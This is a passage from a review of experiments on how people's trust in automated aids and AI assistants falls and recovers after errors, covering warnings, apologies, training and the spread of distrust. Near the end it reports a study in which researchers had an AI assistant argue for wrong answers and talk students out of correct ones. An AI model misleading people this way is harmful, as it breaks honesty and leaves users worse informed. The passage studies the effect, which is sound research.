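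These surveys are hard to explain by ordinary learning alone. An unbiased learner with low trust expects bad news, so good news should surprise her more and change her trust more. If most of the British respondents distrusted the producers of genetically modified food, good news should have had the larger effect. Either of the biases Poortinga and Pidgeon considered could explain why it did not. But news stories differ in importance and credibility, whereas a participant in an automation experiment can usually see whether the aid was right. The surveys make a bias against automation more plausible, but they do not show that one exists.

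One explanation, specific to machines, is that people expect them to be nearly perfect, so even one error comes as a shock. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students at first considered their automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. That explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve them.

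High expectations can make one failure outweigh many successes even when people learn without bias. By the odds rule, an operator who believes that an aid is right 99% of the time needs 99 successes to make up for one failure. Her trust can also fall far below the aid's true reliability for a time. If her 99% belief has only the weight of a single earlier trial, one error cuts her estimate to 49.5%. In that case, she expected too much on too little evidence, but her reaction to the error was reasonable given what she believed. The remedy would be to give operators a realistic idea of the system's reliability before they start, rather than to persuade them to discount its failures.

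Chung and Yang's questionnaire offers little evidence that this explains why some people trust less than others. Disbelievers had the lowest expectations of near-perfect performance, scoring 1.55 out of 5, compared with 1.88 for Bayesian decision makers and 2.14 for oscillators. The groups did not differ significantly in all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless. However, a detector that is wrong a third of the time is a poor test of the explanation, because it soon disappoints almost everyone. Disappointed expectations should matter more when a system has been right for months before it fails.

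### Telling an excess reaction from ordinary learning

An unbiased operator's trust can fall much further than the Bayesian example predicts, because the example assumes that the system's reliability never changes, and real machines can break. Suppose an operator knows that a working sensor gives a wrong reading 2% of the time, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has just broken, in which case every reading will be wrong. Before the next reading, she gives it a 97% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the chance that the sensor is broken rises from 1% to 34%, and she expects the following reading to be right only 65% of the time. If that reading is right, she knows that the sensor still works, and her estimate returns to 98%.

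The operator lost 32 points after one failure and regained them after one success, without any bias. This may be why trust returned so quickly in the simulated car and the pasteurization plant. It may also be part of why explanations helped in the studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, since an operator who knows why an aid sometimes errs has less reason to think it has broken.

Besides collecting trust ratings before and after a failure, a good test could therefore ask people how likely the next output is to be right and whether they think the system has changed. Some people should start with an estimate near 50%, where an unbiased learner reacts equally to successes and failures, and others with an estimate below 50%, where successes should have the larger effect. If failures had the larger effect in both groups, and people did not think the system had changed, that would be strong evidence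 that people overreact to failures.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment that covers parts of this test. Over 50 trials, 200 people judged whether an AI system's answer was right, using only the confidence it reported. After each trial, they learned whether the answer was right. The system was right half the time, so right and wrong answers were equally common. In one group, the system was overconfident, typically reporting about 88% confidence when right and 50% when wrong. In another, it was underconfident, typically reporting 50% when right and 12% when wrong.

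Li and Steyvers modelled each participant's baseline trust, meaning her tendency to believe the system regardless of its reported confidence. After each trial, baseline trust changed by the size of her surprise multiplied by a learning rate:

change in baseline trust = learning rate × (outcome − expected chance of being right)

The model codes each outcome as 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a separate learning rate for each. The equation already accounts for surprise, so a difference between the two rates shows bias, meaning that people gave one outcome extra weight.

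The learning rate was higher for errors when the system was overconfident and higher for correct answers when it was underconfident. A fixed tendency to give failures more weight cannot explain this reversal. People seem to have given more weight to whichever outcome helped them correct the system's reported confidence. However, participants earned a cent for each correct judgment about the system, so they lost no money when it made an error they had predicted. A bias that depends on being let down by the system might therefore not have appeared in this task.

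Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared how people updated their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and reported how accurate they thought it was. Overall, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far (0.52) as Bayes' rule prescribes.

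This average combines reactions to successes and failures, so people could still be overreacting to failures. If people responded half as strongly as they should to both, a failure would lower their trust less, but they would need just as many successes to recover, because halving both weights in the Beta model leaves their ratio unchanged. If they responded fully to failures but hardly at all to successes, they would need many more successes to recover.

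The odds rule predicts the largest asymmetry when a first failure follows a long run of success, but none of these experiments measured how people's estimates changed in that case. Someone with no prior opinion who sees 20 right answers and then a wrong one should lower her estimate from 95.5% to 91.3%. If she lowered it to 80% instead, an experimenter would still have to ask whether she thought the system had broken.

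## What makes trust return sooner or later?

An operator who sees automation fail has to judge whether it is broken or has made a rare mistake. The kind of error, its timing, a warning beforehand and an apology afterwards can all influence that judgment. Experimenters have studied all four, but they have usually measured trust rather than whether people catch the next error.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

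An error seems to damage trust more if the operator could easily have got the answer right herself. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with two experiments in which people searched for targets with an imperfect aid. In the first, the aid missed targets only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on both kinds. Participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials mistrusted it more and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they needed the most help. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence and performed worse overall.

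Misses and false alarms had similar effects in the second experiment. *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) cites military research in which misses harmed trust more than false alarms did, perhaps because a miss has worse consequences in military settings.

An operator can reasonably distrust an aid that fails at something easy. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her aid is good, meaning that it errs on 1% of easy trials and 20% of difficult ones. The other 10% is the chance that it is poor, with error rates of 20% and 40%. She therefore expects it to be right on 78% of difficult trials. A mistake on a difficult trial lowers that figure only to 76%, because even good aids often make such mistakes, whereas a mistake on an easy trial lowers it to 66%.

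These numbers are invented, and the reasoning fails if the tasks that are hard for the machine differ from those that are hard for people. Image-recognition software may miss an obvious target because of an unusual shadow and still find faint ones better than people do. Madhavan and her co-authors suggest telling operators specifically what an aid cannot do, so that operators can judge when it is likely to be more accurate than they are. Because the aid kept making mistakes, the experiments do not show how soon trust would return after a single error on an easy task.

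### Early and late errors

In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues varied when a generally accurate AI system gave bad advice. Their 208 participants evaluated each of 14 legal cases before and after seeing the advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, but soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. The difference in significance does not prove that early errors reduced reliance more than late ones did.

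Kahr and colleagues conclude that trust falls less and recovers faster after a late error, because people have had time to build up trust in the system. Ordinary learning explains the smaller loss but not the faster recovery. If an unbiased learner with no prior opinion sees two right answers and then a wrong one, her estimate of the system's reliability falls from 75% to 60%, and three more right answers restore it. If the error comes after ten right answers, her estimate falls only from 92% to 85%, but she needs 11 more right answers to restore it, and a 14-case session has only three cases left. People whose trust recovers quickly after a late error must be giving recent cases more weight or treating the error as a fluke.

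A student project at the Berlin University Alliance seems to contradict this result. Trust was higher after an early error than after a late one, and participants followed the advice equally closely in both conditions. However, an early error leaves more time for trust to recover, so trust reported in a questionnaire at the end of a session could be higher even if the early error reduced trust more at first. The students also wondered whether most participants had noticed the errors.

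The effect of an error's timing may depend on how much control people have over using the predictions. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that timing no longer had a significant effect on reliance when people had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. Perhaps someone who can adjust a prediction has less reason to abandon the algorithm after one bad result.

In another experiment, people evaluated a social media moderation classifier whose errors came at the beginning, at the end, at random points or not at all. Their trust depended on the timing and severity of the errors as well as on accuracy. The researchers warn that designers could increase trust by arranging for a sequence of outputs to end well, without making the system more reliable.

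### Errors with and without a warning

Drivers trust an automated car more after a failure if the failure came with a warning. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator with a car that drove itself but sometimes needed the driver to take over. Of 72 volunteers, 50 completed usable sessions of four drives, each about five minutes long. Between two and four minutes into every drive, the car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. When it was less than five seconds from a collision, a message to brake appeared in two of the drives but not in the other two.

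After each drive, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decision and how trustworthy it was. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Drivers' trust averaged 4.66 after failures with a warning and 3.90 after failures without one. The warning raised trust by about 1.1 points in light traffic but only half a point in heavy traffic. The paper describes failures without a warning in heavy traffic as the most damaging to trust, but average trust was just as low after such failures in light traffic.

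Part of the difference may reflect drivers' understanding of the system rather than their trust in it. A third of the score comes from a question about understanding, and a message that explains what the driver should do could raise that answer directly. The car also failed in every drive, so the scores cannot be used to measure how far trust fell in either condition.

In a separate questionnaire, the share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle dropped from 74% before the session to 28% after it, although half the failures had come with a warning. Unlike the Ulm experiments, this experiment had no trouble-free driving after the failures, so it offers no evidence that a warning makes trust return sooner.

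Correa-Jullian and colleagues also recorded when drivers took over and how quickly they reacted, but their paper analyses only the questionnaires, so it does not show whether drivers who received warnings became better at noticing a failure when no warning was given.

### Apologies and explanations

A designer can also try to win back the operator's trust with a message displayed or played after an error. Researchers call this trust repair, and much of the work on it in machines has appeared since de Visser, Pak and Shaw discussed the idea in 2018. *Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021) lists four kinds of message: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. An apology expresses remorse, a denial rejects blame and usually points to an outside cause, and an explanation gives the reason for the error.

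Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, compared the effects of regret and explanation. Sixty-six people, most of them students, crossed hostile territory in a video game with a robot that warned of enemies. The robot's first advice was correct. It then advised moving forward because it had detected no enemies, but an enemy appeared. Shortly afterwards, some participants heard that the robot had misclassified the enemy because he was carrying an ally's weapon. Others heard "I am really sorry", both messages, or neither.

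The University of Twente's *PhD defence Esther Kox* reports that trust recovered only when the message expressed regret. Adding an explanation increased the recovery, as *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021) had already reported from the same experiment.

Participants gave this rating before they knew whether the robot's third piece of advice was correct. They had no new evidence about its performance, so the wording of the message seems to have raised their trust. But each group had only 14 to 18 people, and they rated their trust only once after the message. The effect might have faded after a few more pieces of advice.

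### When an apology admits a choice

An apology can have a different effect if it reveals that the system was pursuing someone else's interests. In 2004, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks found something similar in trust between people, using videos of job candidates accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologies repaired trust better than denials when the accusation suggested incompetence, but worse when it suggested dishonesty.

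Quinn looked for the same pattern with automation. Participants played taxi drivers who had ten seconds to choose each customer. A system helped them choose, but it failed on 40 of the 200 trials in each of two blocks. The messages in one block attributed the failures to the system's limitations, such as a lost internet connection, and those in the other attributed them to its priorities, such as sending a customer a more luxurious taxi. One group received an apology after every failure and the other a denial. At the end of each block, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

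| | Failures of ability | Failures of priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

Among the 65 people in the analysis, those who received apologies trusted the system significantly less when the failures came from its priorities. Those who received denials showed no significant difference. Quinn concludes that apologies repair trust after failures of ability but damage it after failures of priorities.

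The experiment cannot establish either effect, because it had no group without a message and no trust rating before the failures. It also gives designers little basis for choosing between an apology and a denial. In a rough comparison of the published averages, denials led to 9.6 points more trust than apologies after failures of priorities (p ≈ 0.08), while apologies led to 2.9 points more trust than denials after failures of ability (p ≈ 0.56).

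The messages also gave different reasons for a failure of priorities. In the apology, the system said it had been trying to please the customer, while in the denial it said the taxi company had forced the decision. A driver who reads the apology learns that the system will probably do the same again, which is a good reason to trust it less. In another simulated military mission, people's view of a partner's ability, goodwill and integrity recovered when the partner explained a failure to warn of danger as an error. When the partner explained it as a choice to put the mission first, only their view of its ability recovered.

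However, participants in the taxi experiment may not have seen the failures of priorities as lapses in integrity. The first 20 participants rated the system's integrity at 4.3 out of 7 after both kinds of failure. The choice between apology and denial also did not significantly affect how much participants said they relied on the system or how long they took on each trial.

### How long do repair messages work?

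The taxi experiment covered a long session, but participants received a new message after every failure, so it does not show how long the effect of one message lasts. An experiment with a language model tracked trust for longer after a single error. Its 68 participants read answers to 20 trivia questions, and only the third answer was wrong. Each participant received one of three kinds of message intended to limit the loss of trust. They rated their overall trust and the reliability of each answer.

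Trust dropped immediately and recovered much more slowly than the reliability ratings. Its recovery followed a logarithmic curve. Each doubling of the number of later answers restored about the same amount of trust, so going from one later answer to two helped about as much as going from eight to 16. The kind of message made no detectable difference to the recovery, but with about 23 people per message, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

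Timing may be one reason these results conflict. Quinn describes an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) in which a simulated robot guided people to an exit. Apologies and promises affected whether people relied on the robot only when it gave them just before the next decision to follow it, not straight after the failure. If so, a message can seem useless because it came too early, or seem to work only because the experimenter measured its effect immediately.

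*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) suggests that such differences in timing partly explain why studies disagree, as do differences in workload, the number of repair attempts, and people's motivation and cognitive abilities. The number of attempts could matter because an operator may accept a first apology, but by the fortieth in 200 trials she has good evidence that apologies don't lead to better performance from the system.

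### When an AI system corrects a mistake

Correcting an error gives people better evidence than apologising for it, but it also draws attention to the error. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, with 157 people who planned a simulated course schedule with a human adviser. In some conditions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then corrected the mistake without help, or an AI assistant caught it, either after the adviser asked it to check or while it was automatically monitoring the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

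The mistake lowered trust in the adviser and willingness to use it again, but correcting the mistake did not raise trust in the AI assistant. Trust in the adviser fell most when no AI was present and least when the AI monitored automatically. However, these differences were not statistically significant, and the six groups averaged only 26 people each.

If participants already expected software to recognise an invalid course, seeing it do so gave them little reason to trust it more, which may explain why the AI received no credit. The adviser had missed something an adviser should know, so participants had good reason to lose trust in the adviser.

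This experiment is only indirect evidence about automation failures because a human made the mistake. If a second system caught an AI agent's error, it might likewise gain little trust while the agent lost some, but people may judge two pieces of software differently from a human adviser and an AI assistant. Each participant had only one interaction, so Kim and colleagues could not observe whether trust in the adviser returned or whether repeated corrections would eventually earn the AI some credit.

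### Restoring trust without restoring calibration

Kox stresses that trust should be calibrated, not as high as possible. A repair message improves calibration if people then accept more of the system's correct outputs without accepting more of its errors. If they accept more of both, the message has raised their trust without helping them tell correct outputs from errors.

Suppose an aid gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a check always exposes a wrong answer. An operator who checks half the answers after a failure will miss about 25 errors. If an apology reassures her and she checks only a fifth, she will miss about 40. The time she saves might justify missing 15 more errors, but the apology gave her no reason to think the aid would make fewer errors.

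An explanation can be more useful than an apology even if it restores less trust. In the video game, participants who heard the explanation learned that the robot could mistake an enemy with an ally's weapon for a friend. They could reasonably trust it less around people with such weapons but as much as before elsewhere. A single rating of overall trust would not show this difference. But an explanation can also raise trust too far, as in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments.

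Restoring trust does help when it has fallen too far, as it had for the people who kept betting cautiously after seeing confidently wrong answers. Telling them the fault was over would have helped, provided it was true. Pareek (2024) points out that better performance often fails to restore trust fully, and can do so only if users can detect the improvement. This is a good reason to tell users when a system has improved. But users who cannot judge its performance themselves are also the ones an unjustified apology could most easily mislead.

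None of these experiments on repair messages tested whether people could catch a later error by themselves. The tasks revealed each failure: a panel turned red in the taxi task, and an enemy appeared in the video game. Kahr and colleagues measured reliance as well as trust, but reliance can fall either because people recognise bad advice or because they have become wary of all advice. Madhavan and colleagues measured how well people found targets, and lower trust went with worse performance.

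In Reichenbach and colleagues' life-support experiment, students kept checking the automation as their trust returned. But they had been told to check, and an operator without such instructions might respond to an apology by checking less.

An experiment with 18 people who followed a language model's guidance through an augmented-reality display gives weak evidence of this danger. Those who trusted the guidance more tended to follow it when it was wrong and performed worse. The sample is very small, and people who were good at the task may simply have trusted the guidance less. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* is a 2025 dissertation whose studies include four work sessions over two weeks and interviews with long-term users of an AI planning tool. It reports that people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, but cautions that the recovery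 in their trust "may not always be appropriate".

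## Does meeting one kind of failure prepare an operator for another?

A diagnostic aid like the one in the life-support task can name the wrong fault or give no alarm when there is one. An operator can catch a wrong diagnosis by opening the readings after an alarm, but she can catch a missed fault only by opening them while nothing seems to be wrong. If she has met only one of these failures, she may have learned to check at the wrong time to catch the other.

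Newer systems can fail in many more ways than older ones. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people about five types of failure by AI agents and how easily they would notice each. People mostly know about the failures that are easy to notice, which they least need to check for. One programmer studied by Dissanayake and colleagues reported treating later outputs as potentially suspicious after an obvious error. As a group, the programmers caught silent defects more often right after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent did a task correctly in between.

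Three small training experiments tested more directly whether what operators learn from one kind of failure carries over to another. It generally did not carry over well, although other research has found that distrust spreads from one device to the next.

### Training with wrong diagnoses

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported the first of these experiments in 2006. According to Bahner and colleagues, some trainees met wrong diagnoses while learning to use the life-support aid, and a control group heard only that the aid might fail. In the test that followed, the trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not open more readings when the aid was reporting no fault, so they had not become more careful about faults it might miss.

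That second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it justified another experiment but isn't firm evidence. The benefit for commission errors is also uncertain. In a version of the experiment with 24 people, published in 2008, experiencing rare failures during training significantly reduced complacency, and the people who followed wrong advice had checked less than the others. However, only about five participants seem to have followed the wrong diagnosis, which is too few to show whether the training prevented such errors.

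### Training with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the procedure. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, while for the rest it made no mistakes. Students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so nobody could overlook a missed alarm.

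Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Measure in the test | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
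| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Necessary readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Commission errors at the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The training had a large effect on the first missed alarm. The percentages are 8 of 10 students in the group that had only been warned and 2 of 11 in the trained group (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.009). These counts leave out two of the 23 students, but even if both went against the pattern, the p-value would be about 0.04. If the faults were evenly spaced, the first missed alarm came about 70 minutes into the test, so the effect of the training lasted through more than an hour of correct performance by the automation.

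The students without this training caught up after meeting one missed alarm in the test. They missed the second silent fault, which came two correctly handled faults later, hardly more often than the trained students did. The second fault did not seem easier to spot, since the trained group did no better on it than on the first. The untrained students' improvement therefore looks like another case of the second-failure advantage, this time for missed alarms.

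Training with missed alarms did not make students more careful about diagnoses. Students who had this training opened a third more readings than the others while the system seemed healthy, but once an alarm sounded, they opened no more of the readings needed to check the diagnosis. They cannot have lacked the skill, because checking a diagnosis uses the same tank levels, flow rates and graphs as watching for a missed alarm.

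The equal rates of commission errors are weaker evidence than the equal rates of checking. By the 14th fault, the students who had no missed alarms in training had met two in the test, so the experiment no longer compared people with and without that experience. The sample of 23 students was also too small to rule out that the training raised or lowered the error rate by 30 percentage points. The checking figures avoid the first problem because they cover only the first nine faults.

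The last two faults offer some evidence that does not depend on comparing the groups. At the 13th fault, 16 of the 23 students noticed that the aid had missed something, but at the 14th, 17 followed its wrong diagnosis. So at least ten students noticed one kind of failure and were misled by another kind at the next fault.

Students who made omission errors were also no more likely than others to make a commission error. How thoroughly they had checked earlier diagnoses was a much better predictor. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it.

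### A separate record for each function

These results suggest that operators keep a separate record for each thing the automation does, and check the part that has failed. Before the last fault, a student trained with missed alarms had met 23 faults across training and the test. The aid had given no alarm for four and correctly diagnosed the other 19, so she had good reason to watch for silent faults but had seen no wrong diagnoses. If she had started with no opinion and learned without bias, she would have estimated that the aid's alarms were 80% reliable (20/25) and its diagnoses 95% reliable (20/21).

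Bahner and colleagues consider this kind of learning desirable because an operator who can tell reliable functions from unreliable ones can direct her effort where it is needed. That is true if her experience is representative. But although the students learned something true about the alarm, the training misled them about the diagnoses, because the aid never gave a wrong one during training even though it was capable of doing so.

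Habit could produce the same results. Missed alarms give operators practice in opening readings when the panel is quiet, and wrong diagnoses give them practice in doing so after an alarm. If operators mainly learn beliefs about each function, a convincing statement from trainers that the diagnoses can also be wrong might be enough. If they mainly learn a routine, they would have to practise checking diagnoses too. The general warning had little visible effect on students' checking of diagnoses, which is slight evidence for habit, but a more specific warning might have worked better.

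### Another test a week later

In a larger experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system that was supposed to detect, diagnose and repair faults automatically. The system worked perfectly for one group, detected every fault but misdiagnosed some for a second, and failed to detect some faults for a third. In the test a week later, everyone worked for three hours with a system that missed some faults and misdiagnosed others.

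People who had trained with undetected faults were very prone to follow the system when it gave a wrong diagnosis. This fits the idea of separate records, since the diagnoses they had seen in training were correct. But people who trained on the perfect system had also seen only correct diagnoses, so separate records alone would make both groups equally likely to accept a wrong one. If training with undetected faults makes people more likely to accept it, something else must be involved. Perhaps operators who are looking for faults the system has missed feel relieved when it reports one, and are less inclined to question the diagnosis.

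The groups' training had given them different levels of trust in the system, but these differences disappeared during the test. That is unsurprising, because three hours with the same system gave everyone similar recent experience. A single trust rating also would not show whether an operator doubted the alarms or the diagnoses.

Wrong diagnoses led to many more errors in this experiment than undetected faults did. This is consistent with Wickens and colleagues' finding that wrong advice harms accuracy more than missing advice does.

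### When distrust spreads

Other researchers have found that distrust spreads beyond the part that failed, but Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, call it an unresolved question whether people's trust is component-specific or system-wide. They give the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle in front, has failed. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated systems.

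Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judge each separately, so a bad aid's mistakes lowered their opinion of a good one.

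With only two aids, the unreliable one made up half the system, which might have encouraged people to judge them as one. Geels, Rice and colleagues (*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, 2011) therefore used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Participants performed better overall when they received information and feedback about the aids, but how often they agreed with each aid still largely reflected the reliability of the whole system.

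*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a further experiment with eight gauges, in which a single unreliable aid still lowered trust in the others. False alarms had a stronger effect than misses, perhaps because an operator sees a false alarm when it happens but may not find out about a miss.

Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys to test whether distrust spreads between devices that do quite different jobs. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 people to imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Respondents rated their trust in the failed device and in four others, such as the aircraft's autopilot and landing gear or the car's power steering and antilock brakes. Other respondents rated the same devices without reading about a failure.

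Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread to the working devices. Their statistics are less decisive, because the main comparison averages the ratings of all five devices, and a large enough drop for the failed device alone could have produced a significant difference. The size of the drop also varied significantly between devices, so people did not treat them all alike. In both surveys, people who reported stronger negative feelings about automation failures lost more trust in the working devices, but these feelings accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in that loss.

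It is reasonable for distrust to spread somewhat, because one failure can point to a cause that affects several devices. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the rental company maintains its cars badly, and that each device has a 20% chance of failing on a trip in a badly maintained car, compared with 1% in a well-maintained one. She would initially put the chance of the antilock brakes failing at 2.9%. If the fuel light then fails, the chance that the car is badly maintained rises to 69%, and the chance that the antilock brakes will fail rises to 14%. In this hypothetical case, she has good reason to trust the brakes less, even if she isn't confusing them with the fuel light.

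### Can both findings be right?

The gauge experiments used several aids that all did the same job, so an operator could easily suppose that they worked the same way and shared the same weaknesses. In the life-support experiments, a single device did two different jobs, raising an alarm and giving a diagnosis, and the operator had to check them at different times. If people generalise by the kind of job, distrust should spread more readily across several similar aids than from an alarm to a diagnosis.

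This cannot be the whole answer, since people in the surveys may have lost some trust in brakes because of a fuel light. Bahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their results conflict with those of Muir and Moray (1996), who found that distrust spread between separate functions of a system. Part of the conflict may come from what the experimenters measured. Lowering several trust ratings at once takes no effort, while checking another function means extra work every time, with no sign that it is needed.

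Another possibility is that distrust does spread, but too weakly for small experiments to detect. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, distrust spread between mathematics and trivia questions at a little over half its original strength. A similar spread from alarms to diagnoses could easily have gone undetected among 23 students. People probably become most careful about the function that failed and perhaps slightly more careful about the rest, but that added care is too small to rely on. AI models may also vary in how far their distrust spreads, since *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that after one component of a system failed, some models became suspicious of components that had never failed.

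Whether it helps for distrust to spread from a failed aid to others depends on whether the others also fail. In the gauge experiments, the spread made people doubt aids that were perfectly reliable. In the life-support experiments, it would have helped students, because the function they still trusted was about to fail.

### Which failures should training include?

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. For the life-support aid, that means covering at least wrong diagnoses and missed alarms. The advice is reasonable given their results, but they did not train anyone on both kinds of failure, and trainees who learn to watch for both may watch less closely for each.

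A trainer with time to cover only one kind of failure should probably choose wrong diagnoses, since they caused the most errors and training with missed alarms did not protect against them. Operators would then still be unprepared for missed alarms, which could matter more in a plant where faults quickly become dangerous. An AI coding agent can fail in too many ways for a trainer to list, so it might be better to teach checks that expose many kinds of error, such as testing the code on unusual inputs.

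Seeing automation fail seems to prepare operators better than being told that it can. In the missed-alarm experiment, both groups had heard the warning, but the group that had also met missed alarms made far fewer omission errors at first. Reichenbach and colleagues also warned everyone, and students who had met a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow the next one. These comparisons measure what experience adds to a general warning. They do not show that instruction is useless, because the experimenters did not test a precise one, such as to open certain readings every minute even when there is no alarm. The students who met missed alarms also got practice in finding a fault without an alarm, and feedback on how well they did it.

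The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The training experiments support this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since some trained students still made errors. But the conclusion is too strong if it means that training cannot reduce such errors at all.

Training with more failures is not necessarily more effective. In another process control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with automation that was either perfect or right only half the time. Which kind they trained with made little difference to their later performance or complacency. People who know that a system used to fail half the time may judge it afresh once they see how it performs now. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid missed a fifth of the faults in training. That is also far more than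 most real systems would miss, so a realistic failure rate might have taught the students less.

The evidence on how long the protection lasts covers hours rather than months. Students trained with missed alarms were still catching silent faults near the end of a 100-minute test on the same day, and those who had met a wrong diagnosis were still checking more two hours later. In the experiment with a week's delay, training could still affect which errors people made, but the clearest lasting effect was a weakness rather than a benefit. An employer who wanted to know how often to repeat the training would need to test people after one, three and six months of ordinary work, using both a kind of failure they had practised and a kind they had not.

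## How do people who oversee AI systems respond to a visible error?

Operators of diagnostic aids usually found out about a failure soon after it happened. People who use AI assistants and agents may not find out for weeks, if at all, because a wrong answer can read as well as a right one and a bug in code an agent wrote may cause no trouble at first.

### Finding out that an assistant was wrong

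One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gave feedback to a randomly chosen subset of 420 psychology students. All 420 answered 30 reasoning questions and then reconsidered five of their answers with advice from an AI assistant. Of these students, 203 discussed each of the five questions with the assistant, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. For each student, the assistant argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of.

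| Assistant's first four answers | Students who gave up the right answer, with feedback | Students who gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

These figures cover the students who had conversations. Those with feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation, and they followed an assistant with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference (p = 0.35), and students who had just received four wrong pieces of advice were no less likely to follow a fifth than students who had received four right ones.

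The first-failure effect can also be strong. After seeing the assistant get four out of four right, 67% of these students let it talk them out of a correct answer. Students who had received the same good advice without feedback gave way 38% of the time. Feedback cut reliance on the bad assistant by 27 percentage points and raised reliance on the good one by 29, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.01 in rough comparisons). Because feedback makes people rely on the assistant according to its record, it protects them from bad advice only if they have already seen the assistant make errors.

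Students without feedback resisted some wrong advice. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they came around to its view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But this resistance did not carry over to the fifth conversation, presumably because without feedback they could not tell whether they had been right to reject the assistant's advice.

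The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in AI assistants and lose it through errors, rather than gaining it through successes. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students who were unsure about a question adopted the assistant's answer about 89% of the time, whatever its record. A good record may still increase trust. In the last experiment, which gave everyone feedback, the AI adviser persuaded about 74% of the people it disagreed with in a first conversation, 90% after four right answers, and 55% after two right and two wrong. The rise to 90% was statistically significant in one comparison but not in another.

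If every right answer had the same effect, these figures imply that each one raised the share of people the AI persuaded by about 4 percentage points and each wrong answer lowered it by about 13.5, just over three times as much. An unbiased learner who started with an estimate of 74% would react nearly three times as strongly to an error as to a success, so the observed ratio is hardly more than ordinary learning predicts. This comparison is rough, because the share of people an adviser persuades is not an estimate of its reliability. Human advisers persuaded fewer people, and their record mattered less. They persuaded people 51% of the time after four right answers and 45% of the time after two right and two wrong.

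Even seeing the assistant make errors gave limited protection to people who were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, students who had seen it get all four questions wrong still adopted its answer to a fifth question 61% of the time when they were unsure. They also could not tell why it had been wrong. They rated honest mistakes about as likely as instructions to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had told the assistant to argue for wrong answers.

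### When the AI contradicts a confident person

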